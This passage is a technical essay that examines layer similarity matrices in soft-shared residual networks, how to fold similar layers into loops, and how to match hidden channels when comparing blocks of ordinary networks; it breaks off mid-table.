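Savarese and Maire stress that these patterns emerge from a matrix with no structure. In their appendix, they put the coefficients in a table A with one row per layer and one column per template, and choose starting values for which AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere). They state that this makes the coefficient vectors of different layers perpendicular, so the LSM also starts as the identity. Savarese's thesis also describes the LSM as changing from an identity matrix to its final form.

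This is correct only if there are as many templates as layers. Each column of A belongs to a template, so AᵀA holds the inner products between templates' columns, while AAᵀ holds the inner products between layers. When A is square, AᵀA = I and AAᵀ = I imply each other. In SWRN 40-8-8, each group has ten layers but only eight templates, so the layers' coefficient vectors cannot all start out perpendicular.

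We can calculate how much similarity must remain. We scale each of the L coefficient vectors to length 1 and let M be the L × L matrix of their signed inner products.

1. The diagonal of M consists of L ones, so its eigenvalues add up to L. (The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions.)
2. The vectors have only k dimensions, so at most k of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
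3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries of M. For a fixed total, that sum is smallest when the k eigenvalues are equal, each being L/k. The squared entries therefore add up to at least k × (L/k)² = L²/k.
4. The diagonal accounts for L of this, which leaves at least L²/k − L for the L(L − 1) entries off the diagonal.

Dividing by the number of those entries and taking the square root gives

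root-mean-square similarity ≥ √((L − k) / (k(L − 1)))

The minimum root-mean-square similarity is √(2/72), or 0.17, for L = 10 and k = 8, and √(2/20), or 0.32, for L = 6 and k = 4. Both are well below the value for random directions, 1/√k, which is 0.35 with eight templates and 0.5 with four. When AᵀA = I, the similarity equals the minimum if all the layers' coefficient vectors have the same length.

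For SWRN 40-8-8, the mistake hardly affects the conclusion. The matrix entries start at around 0.17, which looks almost black in a greyscale image, and some end near 1.

With two templates and six layers, it would matter a great deal, because the minimum is then 0.63. Any six lines through one point in a plane also include a pair at most 30 degrees apart, which has a similarity of at least 0.87. Some layers in such a network therefore look alike before training begins.

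### From coefficient similarity to weight similarity

The coefficients affect the convolution only through the weights. The cosine similarity between two layers' coefficients can differ from the cosine similarity between their weights, because the templates may have different lengths or point in similar directions.

Let G be the k × k table of inner products between templates, so that the entry in row a and column b is ⟨T(a), T(b)⟩. Each layer's weights are a sum of templates, and multiplying out the sums for two layers gives

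⟨W(i), W(j)⟩ = Σₐ Σᵦ αₐ(i) G(a, b) αᵦ(j) = α(i)ᵀ G α(j)

where a and b run over the k templates. The cosine of the weights is therefore

cos(W(i), W(j)) = α(i)ᵀ G α(j) / √(α(i)ᵀ G α(i) × α(j)ᵀ G α(j))

If the templates are perpendicular and equally long, G is a multiple of the identity and this equals the cosine of the coefficients. That is nearly the case before training, when the templates are high-dimensional random vectors of similar length, but training doesn't enforce either condition. For example, weight decay shrinks every template, and a template that the layers hardly use receives little gradient to offset the shrinkage.

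As a bad case, suppose two perpendicular templates have lengths 1 and 10, and two layers use them with coefficients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The coefficient similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98, so the pair would look like an excellent candidate for tying in the LSM. But the inner product of the layers' weights multiplies each template's term by its squared length, which gives 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so the weights are perpendicular. With the same coefficients, the gap between the two similarities is smaller when the templates' lengths are closer.

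| Lengths of the two templates | Coefficient similarity | Weight similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.98 | 0 |

Coefficient similarity can also understate how similar two layers' weights are. If two templates have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and one layer uses only the first while another uses only the second, the layers' coefficients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coefficient similarity is then 0, although the weights have a similarity of 0.95.

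Changing the templates can change the similarity matrix without changing the network. In an example from Savarese with five layers and four templates, the coefficients of layer 3 are −1.5 times those of layer 1, and the coefficients of layer 4 are twice those of layer 2. Layer 5 has a similarity of 0.41 with layers 2 and 4. If the weights of layers 1, 2 and 5 are used as the templates instead, the coefficient vectors of the five layers become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1.5, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The similarity of layer 5 with layers 2 and 4 drops to 0, while layers 1 and 3 still have a similarity of 1, as do layers 2 and 4.

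Entries of exactly 1 are therefore reliable, but lower entries depend partly on an arbitrary choice of templates. The cosine of the weights is the same for every choice. It also takes little computation, because with four templates G has only ten different entries, and once these are computed, each pair of layers needs only a few multiplications.

In stage 2, each weight tensor in a soft-shared group has 921,600 numbers, but the tensors are all mixtures of the same k templates, so they lie in a space with only k dimensions. The chance level for k dimensions therefore applies to them, as does the minimum similarity derived above. The chance level of 0.0008 is appropriate only for layers that learn their weights independently.

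### A checklist

1. For every pair of layers in a group, compute the cosine of the coefficients and the cosine of the weights. Where they disagree, go by the weights. Record the signs, and for the second convolution of each block also the length of the weights.
2. Compare the results with the chance level for k dimensions, taking into account how many pairs there are. If k is smaller than the number of layers, also calculate the minimum, or compute the matrix once before training starts.
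3. Average the pairs that hold the same place in their blocks separately from the pairs that don't. A difference between the two averages is a numerical test for a chessboard, which is more reliable than judging an image by eye.
4. Train the network again with several other seeds and count how often each pair matches. Use the matrix of a single run only to decide which layers to tie in that run's network.

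## Folding similar layers into a loop

Once you know which layers match, you can fold the network by making similar layers share one set of weights and rerouting the connections so that the signal goes back through an earlier layer instead of on to a near-copy of it. Savarese and Maire list the main steps on their poster, and their paper adds a way to handle opposite signs. The version below also fills in some details they leave open.

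1. Choose a threshold. Pairs of layers with a similarity above it are candidates for tying. With few templates the threshold has to be higher, because a tenth of all pairs of random four-number vectors already exceed 0.8.
2. Pick the pairs. Both layers must belong to the same group. To get a loop of whole residual blocks, both convolutions of one block must match their counterparts in another.
3. Correct the sign. If the cosine between layers i and j is negative, reverse the sign of layer j's coefficients and multiply its input by −1. The two changes cancel because a convolution is linear. The −1 has to come after the ReLU, directly before the convolution.
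4. Tie the coefficients by giving layer j those of layer i.
5. Redraw the connections. Connect layer j − 1 to layer i and layer i to layer j + 1, then delete layer j. Keep its normalisation settings for use on that pass.
6. If the group now has fewer distinct layers than templates, compute each layer's weights once and discard the templates.
7. Measure the error again, using images that played no part in choosing the threshold or the pairs.

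### Six layers become a loop of two

In the second stage of SWRN 28-10-4, the chessboard pattern means that layers 3 and 5 can take the weights of layer 1, and layers 4 and 6 those of layer 2. These four ties leave only layers 1 and 2, which form one residual block that runs three times:

repeat three times: x ← x + W(2) ∗ ReLU(N₂(W(1) ∗ ReLU(N₁(x))))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the normalisation steps. Savarese and Maire report that this fold raises the error by 0.02%. They must mean percentage points, or two more errors in 10,000 test images, because 0.02% of an error rate near 4% would amount to less than a tenth of an image. This is a net change, and it would be the same if the folded network misclassified 12 images that the original got right and corrected 10 that it got wrong, so counting the changed predictions would also be useful.

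| Form of the six layers | Weights stored | Convolutions run per image |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary layers | 5.53 million | 6 |
| Four templates | 3.69 million | 6 |
| Folded into two layers | 1.84 million | 6 |

Folding halves the storage the soft-shared stage needs. Savarese and Maire also draw loops in stage 3, where each layer has four times as many weights, so the same fold would save four times as much. But folding a network with only two templates into two layers would save nothing, because two templates need as much storage as two layers.

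The amount of computation stays the same. The six convolutions still take about 236 million multiplications each, or 1.4 billion in total per image. In *SPIN*, Lin, Prabhu and colleagues found the same result with ConvMixer, a convolutional network whose layers all have the same shape. When each pair of neighbouring layers shared weights, the network shrank from 20.5 million to about 11 million parameters but still took 5.03 billion operations per image.

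Saving computation requires removing passes through the loop. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) does this for image transformers by training the network to skip the intermediate steps of a repeated block. This further reduces accuracy in image segmentation, which requires a label for every part of the image.

### A stage that repeats out of order

In stage 2 of SWRN 40-8-8, the blocks run in the order A, B, B, A, B, where A is layers 1 and 2 and B is layers 3 and 4. Layer by layer, the folded stage therefore runs like this:

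| Position in the stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Layer 4 runs three times. After the first run the signal goes back to layer 3, after the second it goes back to layer 1, and after the third it leaves the stage. Loop arrows in a diagram don't determine this order on their own, so Savarese and Maire colour the arrows by priority and let the signal follow each coloured arrow only once per stage. A program for the folded network would store the order as the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4.

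The order of layers matters even when the layers are the same. *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the patterns A, B, A, B and A, A, B, B have the same depth and number of parameters but perform different computations. In the ConvMixer experiments, networks with the A, A, B, B pattern reached 73.29% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.80% for networks with the A, B, A, B pattern. Training failed altogether when layers were assigned at random.

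Folding all three stages reduces SWRN 40-8-8 from 40 distinct layers to 24, although the signal still passes through 40. Ten of the 24 never took part in sharing, so the other 30 original layers have become 14. In stage 2, eight templates with 4.72 million weights become four layers with 2.36 million.

The test error rises by less than 0.3%, even though some of the tied layers have a similarity of only about 0.8. If this again means percentage points, the network makes fewer than 30 additional errors per 10,000 images. That is a small increase for removing 16 layers' worth of independent weights, but it isn't negligible, since soft sharing without dropout improved WRN 28-10 by 0.26 points in the same study.

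### How much a tie changes the weights

Suppose you keep layer i and remove layer j, and the cosine between their weights is c. You can use layer i's weights at any scale, because one extra number can multiply the output of the convolution. The best scale leaves the same relative error as for coefficient vectors, because it reproduces only the part of layer j's weight vector that lies along layer i's:

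relative weight change = √(1 − c²)

The best multiplier is c‖W(j)‖/‖W(i)‖. It is negative when c is negative, so it corrects the sign as well as the length. The poster's rule sets one coefficient vector equal to plus or minus the other, which doesn't preserve the length. The multiplier is therefore worth storing for the second convolution of a block, where length matters.

| Cosine between layers | Change if one layer takes the other's weights | Change to each if both move halfway | Lowest cosine between two layers tied to the same third |
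|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 32% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 22% | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 16% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7% | 0.96 |

Savarese and Maire's figure of 0.8 refers to the coefficients, so tying layers may change their weights by more or less than 60%, depending on the templates.

Moving both layers to the direction halfway between them spreads the change across both, so each changes by √((1 − c)/2). Lin and colleagues compared similar choices when they merged pairs of layers in a trained ConvMixer and then trained it further. Starting from the first layer's weights gave 73.23% accuracy, and starting from the average gave 74.81%. A weighted average, with weights learned for each channel, gave 75.15%, close to the 75.71% without sharing.

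The last column of the table applies to groups of three or more layers. In stage 2 of SWRN 40-8-8, layers 5 and 9 both reuse the weights of layer 3. If each had a cosine of 0.8 with layer 3, their cosine with each other could be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. Two layers can therefore both pass a similarity threshold with a third without being similar to each other, so it's safer to compare all the layers in a group with one another before tying them.

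### Why the error can stay low

The effect of changing a layer's weights depends on its inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and weights (4, 3), and we replace the weights with (4, 0), the closest multiple of (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.8, and the weights change by 60%. If the inputs vary independently around zero with typical sizes of 10 and 1, the output has a typical size of about 40 and the error a typical size of 3, or 7% of the output. If the sizes are 1 and 10 instead, the error is 99% of the output. Normalisation gives individual channels similar sizes, but neighbouring pixels and related channels tend to vary together, so some combinations of inputs still vary far more than others.

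The shortcut around each residual block also reduces the relative error. If a block's output is a fifth as long as the residual stream it is added to, a 60% error in the output is a 12% error in the stream. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) measured the ratio of output length to stream length in several residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that later blocks generally make smaller changes to the stream.

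Some networks withstand much bigger changes than weight tying. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one block at a time to its initial random weights in trained residual networks without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, this raised the error of a 152-layer network from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%, excluding resets of the first block in each stage. The error of a 50-layer network rose more, from 8.40% to 9.77%. Blocks that withstood the reset also withstood new random weights. In a small fully connected network, how far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't obviously predict how much damage a reset would do.

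A small rise in error is therefore weak evidence that two tied layers were doing the same thing, since the network might have done nearly as well with unrelated weights there. A useful control would tie the same number of dissimilar layers, or change the weights by the same amount in random directions, and measure how much further the error rises. Savarese and Maire give no figures for such a control. For SWRN 28-10-4, the regular chessboard pattern in the matrix supports the claim independently of the error. Layers tied at a similarity near 0.8 are better described as similar enough to share weights in this network than as the same. Testing one replacement at a time gives more direct evidence.

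Savarese and Maire don't say whether they trained the folded networks further. The steps on their poster include no retraining, and they refer in the paper to an approximation made in folding, so they probably measured the error without retraining. If they did retrain, the low error would be even weaker evidence, because training can make a working loop out of layers with very different weights.

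In an extreme case from language models, folding worked fairly well even though the original weights were not close to equal. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Folding Language Models into Themselves*, folded each pair of neighbouring layers in a 4-billion-parameter transformer. The difference between two neighbours' weights was larger than either layer's weights, which for weight vectors of equal length means a cosine below 0.5. The neighbours' additions to the residual stream had a mean cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for layers half the network apart. The second pass through each folded layer had a small correction and its own normalisation settings. After training on 22 billion tokens (pieces of text) to imitate the original, the folded model kept an average of 84% of the original's scores on eight benchmarks.

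### Where folding goes wrong

Two layers with equal convolution weights may still have different normalisation settings. The residual stream changes as blocks add to it, so each pass through a loop may need its own mean and variance. Savarese and Maire don't say whether their tied layers kept separate settings.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found that separate normalisation settings for each pass are important when a network trains with shared blocks from the start. In each stage of a 110-layer residual network, they made all blocks from the fifth onwards share everything, including normalisation. The signal exploded as it passed through the repeated blocks, and the network did worse on validation images than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. They then gave each pass its own mean, variance, scale and shift, and started the scales at 0.1. With these changes, the error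 on CIFAR-10 was 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the 110-layer network without sharing. Separating the means and variances mattered most.

Keeping the settings separate takes little memory. In stage 2 of SWRN 28-10-4, each normalisation step has four numbers for each of its 320 channels, so the six steps need 7,680 numbers, compared with 1.84 million weights in the folded layers. After tying, the means and variances also need to be recomputed on training images, because the stored values were computed with the old weights.

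Errors can also build up over several ties, because each tie changes the input to every later block, including later passes through the same loop. Jacobs and colleagues warn that small errors can compound this way and make a looped network diverge from the original. They rebuilt an image transformer from two looped blocks, trained to reproduce the features at every layer of the original, and the result kept 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy.

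Tests of single layers don't reveal this problem. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that deeper residual networks could withstand resetting certain blocks one at a time, but not all of those blocks at once. By choosing carefully, they could still reset up to half of the layers together. It is therefore safer to start with the most similar pair, add one tie at a time, and measure the error after each. For the same reason, the 16 layers removed from SWRN 40-8-8 are better evidence than a single successful tie would be.

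Finally, the test images shouldn't influence the threshold. If you fold a network at ten thresholds and report the lowest test error, that result will be partly luck. Savarese and Maire don't explain how they chose their similarity threshold for tying layers. By default, their released code sets aside 10% of the training images for validation and keeps the test set for the final evaluation. You can compare thresholds on those 5,000 validation images and then test only the network you choose. A single validation image changes the error by 0.02 percentage points, as much as the whole reported increase from folding SWRN 28-10-4, so differences of that size shouldn't decide between two thresholds. Folding networks from several training runs at each threshold gives a steadier comparison.

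## Comparing the weights of an ordinary network

Savarese and Maire found repeated layers in networks that they had designed to make repetition easy. They write in a figure caption that ordinary convolutional networks have "no similarity between parameters of different layers". The caption gives no numbers and doesn't name a network. The only measure it defines is the LSM.

The LSM can't support this claim, however. An ordinary network is a soft-shared network in which each layer has its own template, with a coefficient of 1 for that template and 0 for the others. The coefficient vectors are perpendicular by construction, so the LSM would be the identity even if all the layers had equal weights. To compare the layers of an ordinary network, you need the cosine between whole weight tensors. The claim is probably true by that measure, but it would probably also be true of a network that repeated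 the same block.

### Identical blocks with unrelated weights

Reordering a block's hidden channels rearranges its weights without changing its function. We can estimate how much this affects the cosine using a block from stage 2 of WRN 28-10, which has 320 hidden channels. Its first convolution has 320 filters, one per hidden channel, each with 320 × 3 × 3 = 2,880 numbers. We assume that the filters have the same norm and are perpendicular to one another.

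If we copy the block and put the copy's hidden channels in a random order, each channel that stays in its place adds 1/320 to the cosine between the original's first convolution and the copy's, and each channel that moves adds nothing. A random reordering leaves one channel in place on average, however many channels there are, so the average cosine is 1/320, or about 0.003. More than a third of all reorderings leave no channel in place, which makes the cosine exactly 0. The second convolution gives the same result, because its weights move with the hidden channels they multiply.

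Two unrelated tensors of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.001, so a perfect copy of a block with its channels reordered is almost indistinguishable from an unrelated block. In practice, you would expect the channel order to differ between blocks, because each block starts from its own random weights and nothing in training pushes channels that no other block uses to line up.

Real filters aren't perpendicular to each other, which can cause the opposite error. If every pair of filters has a cosine of r, the average cosine between the block and its reordered copy is r + (1 − r)/320. With r = 0.1, it is 0.103. But a block with quite different filters could also reach 0.1 if its filters had the same average as the first block's. So a modest raw cosine may mean only that two layers have similar average filters.

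### Why shared templates avoid the problem

In a soft-shared group, every layer's filter for channel 17 is a mixture of the templates' filters for channel 17. Reordering the templates' channels reorders them in all the layers at once, so the layers stay comparable.

The contrast between soft-shared and ordinary networks could therefore have two explanations. Soft sharing may lead training to repeat layers more often, or it may only reveal repetition that a raw comparison of ordinary weights would miss. Savarese and Maire's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

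Recurrent networks provide some evidence that layers trained separately can really end up with different weights. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built recurrent networks from copied modules and compared the weights connecting successive modules. The mean correlation of these weights across modules was only 0.05 to 0.14 when they were trained directly, compared with 0.67 to 0.90 when one small network generated them all. Since the modules are copies, their units should already be in the same order, so reordering probably doesn't explain the low correlations.

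### Matching the hidden channels

Research on merging separately trained networks offers a way to undo the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) searches for the order of one network's units that brings its weights as close as possible to another's. The paper estimates that a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer residual network, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent orderings, which is too many to try.

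For a single layer, though, the best order is easy to find. You make a table of the similarity between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, then pair the units off to make the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly.

Pairing off the most similar units first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose unit 1 of the first layer has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two units of the second layer, and unit 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing has a total of 1.6.

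Whole networks are harder to match because reordering one layer's outputs also reorders the next layer's inputs, so the orders can't be chosen independently. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly optimal answer for networks with more than two layers. Their method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then repeats this for other layers until nothing improves. This takes from seconds to a few minutes.

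Comparing two blocks within a stage avoids this difficulty. Both blocks read from the same residual stream and write to it, so their stream channels are already in the same order. Only the hidden channels need matching. Let uₐ be the weights leading into hidden channel a of the first block, and vₐ the weights leading out of it. For hidden channel b of the second block, call them u′ᵦ and v′ᵦ. The similarity of the two channels is

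M(a, b) = ⟨uₐ, u′ᵦ⟩ + ⟨vₐ, v′ᵦ⟩

Solving a single assignment problem then gives the order that maximises the total. This total is the inner product of the two blocks' weights after reordering, so the same order also maximises their cosine. With 320 hidden channels, filling in the table takes about 590 million multiplications, less than half the number that the six sharing convolutions in stage 2 perform on one image.

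Results for whole networks show that matching can uncover a lot of hidden similarity. Ainsworth and colleagues measured the loss barrier between two networks, which is how far the loss (the error measure that training minimises) rises along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's. The barrier was high without matching, but matching eliminated it between wide 20-layer residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by 67% on ImageNet.

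At the standard width, the barrier between the CIFAR-10 networks remained. Either the algorithm missed a good order, or the networks differed in ways that no reordering can fix. A low barrier also doesn't imply a high cosine, since networks with fairly different weights can have good networks between them.

### A procedure for comparing blocks

The following steps apply this to wide residual networks, in which normalisation and the ReLU come before each convolution.

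1. Choose pairs of blocks from the same stage whose weight tensors have the same shapes. Compare first convolutions with first convolutions and second with second, since the two play opposite roles. In WRN 28-10, three blocks per stage are comparable, which gives only nine pairs in the whole network.
2. Remove arbitrary differences in scale. Multiply the first convolution's weights for each stream channel by the size of the learned normalisation scale for that channel. Then bring the weights leading into each hidden channel to length 1, and reverse their signs if the hidden channel's own normalisation scale is negative. Multiply the weights leading out of the channel by the size of that scale. Finally, bring each convolution as a whole to the same length, so that both count equally in the matching.
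3. Compute M and solve the assignment problem.
4. Apply the new order to the original block, including the normalisation settings of its hidden channels, and run it on a few images. Its output should be the same as before, apart from rounding. If it isn't, there is a mistake in the code.
5. Compute the cosine for each convolution separately, and keep the similarity of every matched pair of channels. An average of 0.3 could mean that all the channels are slightly alike or that a third of them have near-perfect partners.
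6. Repeat the matching on controls.
7. Report the raw cosine, the matched cosine and the controls together, for several training runs.

The controls are necessary because matching raises the similarity of any two blocks, including random ones. With 320 hidden channels, each channel has 5,760 incoming and outgoing weights. Two random vectors of that size have a typical cosine of 0.013, but the best of 320 candidates averages about 2.9 times as much, or 0.038. Matching can't raise the similarity of random blocks above this on average, because no assignment can do better than give every channel its best partner. The table shows the effect for the three stages of WRN 28-10, treating both convolutions as one long vector and assuming that every channel's weight vector has the same norm.

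| Hidden channels | Shuffled copy, before matching | Unrelated blocks, before matching | Unrelated blocks, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.006 | 0.0015 | up to about 0.05 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.0007 | up to about 0.04 |
| 640 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | up to about 0.03 |

After matching, the shuffled copy has a cosine of 1, so the method easily separates real copies from unrelated blocks. Partial similarity is harder to judge. A matched cosine of 0.04 would not be evidence of similarity, even though it is more than 50 times the chance level for unmatched blocks.

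Random weights are the simplest control. Matching the same network's weights before training shows how much similarity was there from the start. A stricter control shuffles the stream channels of a trained block, using the same random order for its inputs and outputs. This preserves every kernel and the length of every filter, but the block no longer reads and writes the same channels as its neighbours. If the real pair is no more similar after matching than the shuffled pair, the two blocks have similar-looking weights but don't do the same thing to the stream.

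With three or more blocks, you can also check whether the matchings between pairs are consistent. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining trained networks, points out that most matching methods work on pairs and align one network to a chosen reference. Separate matchings don't have to agree with one another. Matching block A to B and then B to C takes each channel in A to a channel in C, which may differ from the one that a direct match between A and C would give. The two routes should agree for most channels if the blocks repeat one operation, but for only about one channel in 320 if the blocks are unrelated.

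Even a careful comparison can miss repetition. Ainsworth and colleagues note that networks can be rearranged in ways other than reordering channels, such as by moving features from one layer to another. If each block changes the residual stream only slightly, the next block receives nearly the same input, so a hidden channel could often be in either block. Two pairs of blocks might then compute the same thing overall even though no single block matches another. A low matched cosine is therefore much better evidence of difference than a low raw cosine, but doesn't prove that the blocks aren't repeating the same computation.

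### Matching layers of one transformer

No published study appears to have applied such matching to the blocks of a single convolutional network. The closest test uses transformers. In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) matched the hidden units of several neighbouring feed-forward sublayers, averaged the weights, and made all of these sublayers use the average. A feed-forward sublayer resembles a residual block with two convolutions in that both map the residual stream to hidden units and back.

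To match the units, they ran about 10,000 text or image inputs through the network and measured how strongly each unit's activity in one sublayer correlated with each unit's activity in another. This method uses the network's activity instead of its weights. Ainsworth and colleagues had found that the two approaches work about equally well for separate networks, although matching weights is far faster and needs no data.

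In one of the networks, a 12-layer image transformer, merging removed a third of the feed-forward sublayers and 22% of the parameters. After further training, the merged network's accuracy on ImageNet was 79.2%, about one percentage point below the original's. Matching the units before averaging consistently gave better results than averaging them in their existing order, especially when many sublayers were merged. Comparing layers of the same network in their existing unit order therefore misses some of the correspondence between them.

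It is less clear how similar the sublayers were to begin with. Before the further training, some groups of neighbouring sublayers merged much better than others. Afterwards, three randomly chosen groups reached accuracies of 79.5%, 78.5% and 78.9%, about the same as the group that had looked best. Training evidently makes up for most of the differences, so the final accuracy doesn't measure how similar the sublayers were. Verma and colleagues also found that many feed-forward sublayers had similar outputs on real data, but similar outputs don't require similar weights.

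They write that the method may work on other architectures but that they didn't test this. Savarese and Maire's statement therefore remains untested on the weights of an ordinary convolutional network, though anyone with a trained wide residual network could test it in minutes.

If you merge matched blocks, you have to deal with the normalisation statistics again. *Model Merging* describes how averaging two aligned networks changes the mean and standard deviation of their activations, and restoring both greatly improves the result.

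### Do weights change smoothly with depth?

Other studies have compared neighbouring layers to see whether weights change gradually through a network. If they do, each layer is nearly a copy of the one before, even if the first and last layers have little in common. The question comes from work on neural ordinary differential equations, which treats a deep residual network as a continuous process with depth as time. That treatment requires the weights to approach a smooth function of depth as the number of layers grows.

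Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, tested this by training networks of many different depths. In their fully connected networks, where every unit can affect every other, layer k updates the residual stream h by

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + δₖ σ(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

Here σ is the nonlinear function, Aₖ and bₖ are the layer's weights, and δₖ is a learned number that scales the layer's contribution. Some networks used ReLU, and others used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Both kinds learned an artificial task with ten input numbers and a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which each image was reduced to 25 numbers.

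| Network | Task | Depth | How weights vary with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | artificial | 3 to 10,321 layers | smoothly |
| Fully connected, tanh | MNIST | 3 to 942 layers | smoothly |
| Fully connected, ReLU | artificial | 3 to 10,321 layers | a trend plus large jumps |
| Fully connected, ReLU | MNIST | 3 to 942 layers | a trend plus large jumps |
| Convolutional, ReLU | CIFAR-10 | 8 to 121 blocks | neither pattern |

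With tanh, a plot of a single weight across 9,100 layers is a smooth curve. After correcting for how weights shrink as networks get deeper, the largest difference between neighbouring layers falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Going from 100 layers to 10,000 makes this difference ten times smaller.

With ReLU, the same kind of plot is jagged, and the running total of the weight's values across layers wanders like a random walk. When Cohen and colleagues removed the jumps between layers and kept only the smooth trend, the training loss on the artificial task became about ten times larger. Doing the same to the tanh networks had no noticeable effect.

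The nonlinear function may not be the only reason for the difference. All the layers of a tanh network had the same δ, while each ReLU layer had its own δ, whose sign kept changing from layer to layer.

These layers have no hidden units, so reordered hidden units can't explain the jagged weights. Each layer's output goes straight into the residual stream, whose channels are in the same order at every layer. But the order of the layers themselves may be partly arbitrary. When thousands of layers each add a tiny amount, swapping two neighbours hardly changes the result. A network could therefore repeat a few kinds of layer in a jumbled sequence, and its weights would look like noise when plotted against depth. Comparing every pair of layers, rather than only neighbours, would reveal this repetition.

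The convolutional networks had two convolutions per block, which made them closer to ordinary networks, but they had no batch normalisation. Differences between neighbouring blocks' weights did not shrink as depth increased. On its own, this is weak evidence against repetition, because the study's procedure doesn't match the blocks' hidden channels. Two blocks that differ only in the order of their hidden channels would also show large differences.

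Reordering doesn't change the overall size of a block's weights, so the findings about size are more informative. The largest weights were about as large in deep networks as in shallow ones, and the combined size of all the weights hardly grew. Cohen and colleagues infer that only a limited number of weights remain large as more blocks are added. The rest must be small, and weight decay would encourage this wherever the weights aren't needed.

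A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023), reports that the error of these networks on CIFAR-10 was 6.64% with 8 blocks, 5.98% with 20 and 6.37% with 121, so the last hundred blocks didn't help. Together with the small weights, this suggests that many blocks in very deep networks are redundant because they do little, rather than because they repeat what others do. This is another reason to record the lengths of the weights, which cosine similarity ignores.

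Cont and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size when training the tanh networks. The learning rate changed how quickly the weights and the scale δ shrink with depth, but the batch size made little difference.

In *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022) trained 1,000-layer residual networks from different starting weights. Each layer's starting weights are usually independent of the other layers', but some of these networks started with weights that already varied gradually with depth. How smoothly the trained weights varied with depth depended strongly on this choice. Similar weights in neighbouring layers can therefore be left over from the start of training, so the untrained network is a useful control.

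### Kernels that recur across layers

Similarity is easier to find at the much smaller scale of individual kernels. The clearest cases come from depthwise-separable networks, which split a convolution into two steps. A depthwise convolution first applies a separate kernel to each channel, and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, examine kernels from ConvNeXt, a modern network of this type. Sorting the learned kernels into clusters gives eight typical shapes, which the paper calls "master key filters". Simple formulas describe these shapes well. Each formula blurs the image, and some then take differences between neighbouring positions, which picks out edges and similar features. In a reduced version of ConvNeXt, eight fixed kernels built from such formulas gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet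 as kernels learned from scratch.

So different layers can use the same few kernels with little loss. They can still compute different things, because a layer's function also depends on which channels each kernel is applied to and how the results are combined. Suppose one layer blurs channel 1 and detects edges in channel 2, another detects edges in channel 1 and blurs channel 2, and each adds the results. Both layers use the same two kernels, but if those kernels are perpendicular, the cosine between the layers' weights is 0.

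The mixing step also has far more weights. In a depthwise-separable layer with 320 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, the kernels have 2,880 weights and the 1 × 1 convolution has 102,400. Even if two such layers had identical kernels, more than 97% of their weights could differ. The success of the fixed kernels suggests that layers differ mostly in their 1 × 1 convolutions.

An ordinary convolution has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so a layer with 320 input and 320 output channels has 102,400 kernels. If each kernel were one of eight equally long, perpendicular shapes, chosen at random, two unrelated layers would have a cosine of about 1/8. That is more than 100 times the chance level for random weights, even though the layers would share only their set of kernel shapes. Shuffling the stream channels guards against mistaking this for a real match, since the shuffled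 block keeps all its kernels and would score just as high.

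## Whether ordinary residual networks repeat one operation

Two residual blocks can compute the same function with weights that look unrelated, because the order of their hidden channels is arbitrary. Several groups have therefore examined how the blocks of ordinary networks change the features passing through them. Some conclude that the blocks within a stage repeat nearly the same step, while others conclude that the network isn't carrying out an iterative method at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as repetition.

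### Loops that do as well as ordinary networks

Liao and Poggio conjectured that residual networks work well because they approximate loops. If so, forcing the blocks of a stage to share weights should do little harm. To test this, they used pairs of networks with the same layout, one with separate weights for each block and one with shared weights.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters, separate weights | Parameters, shared weights |
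|---|---|---|---|
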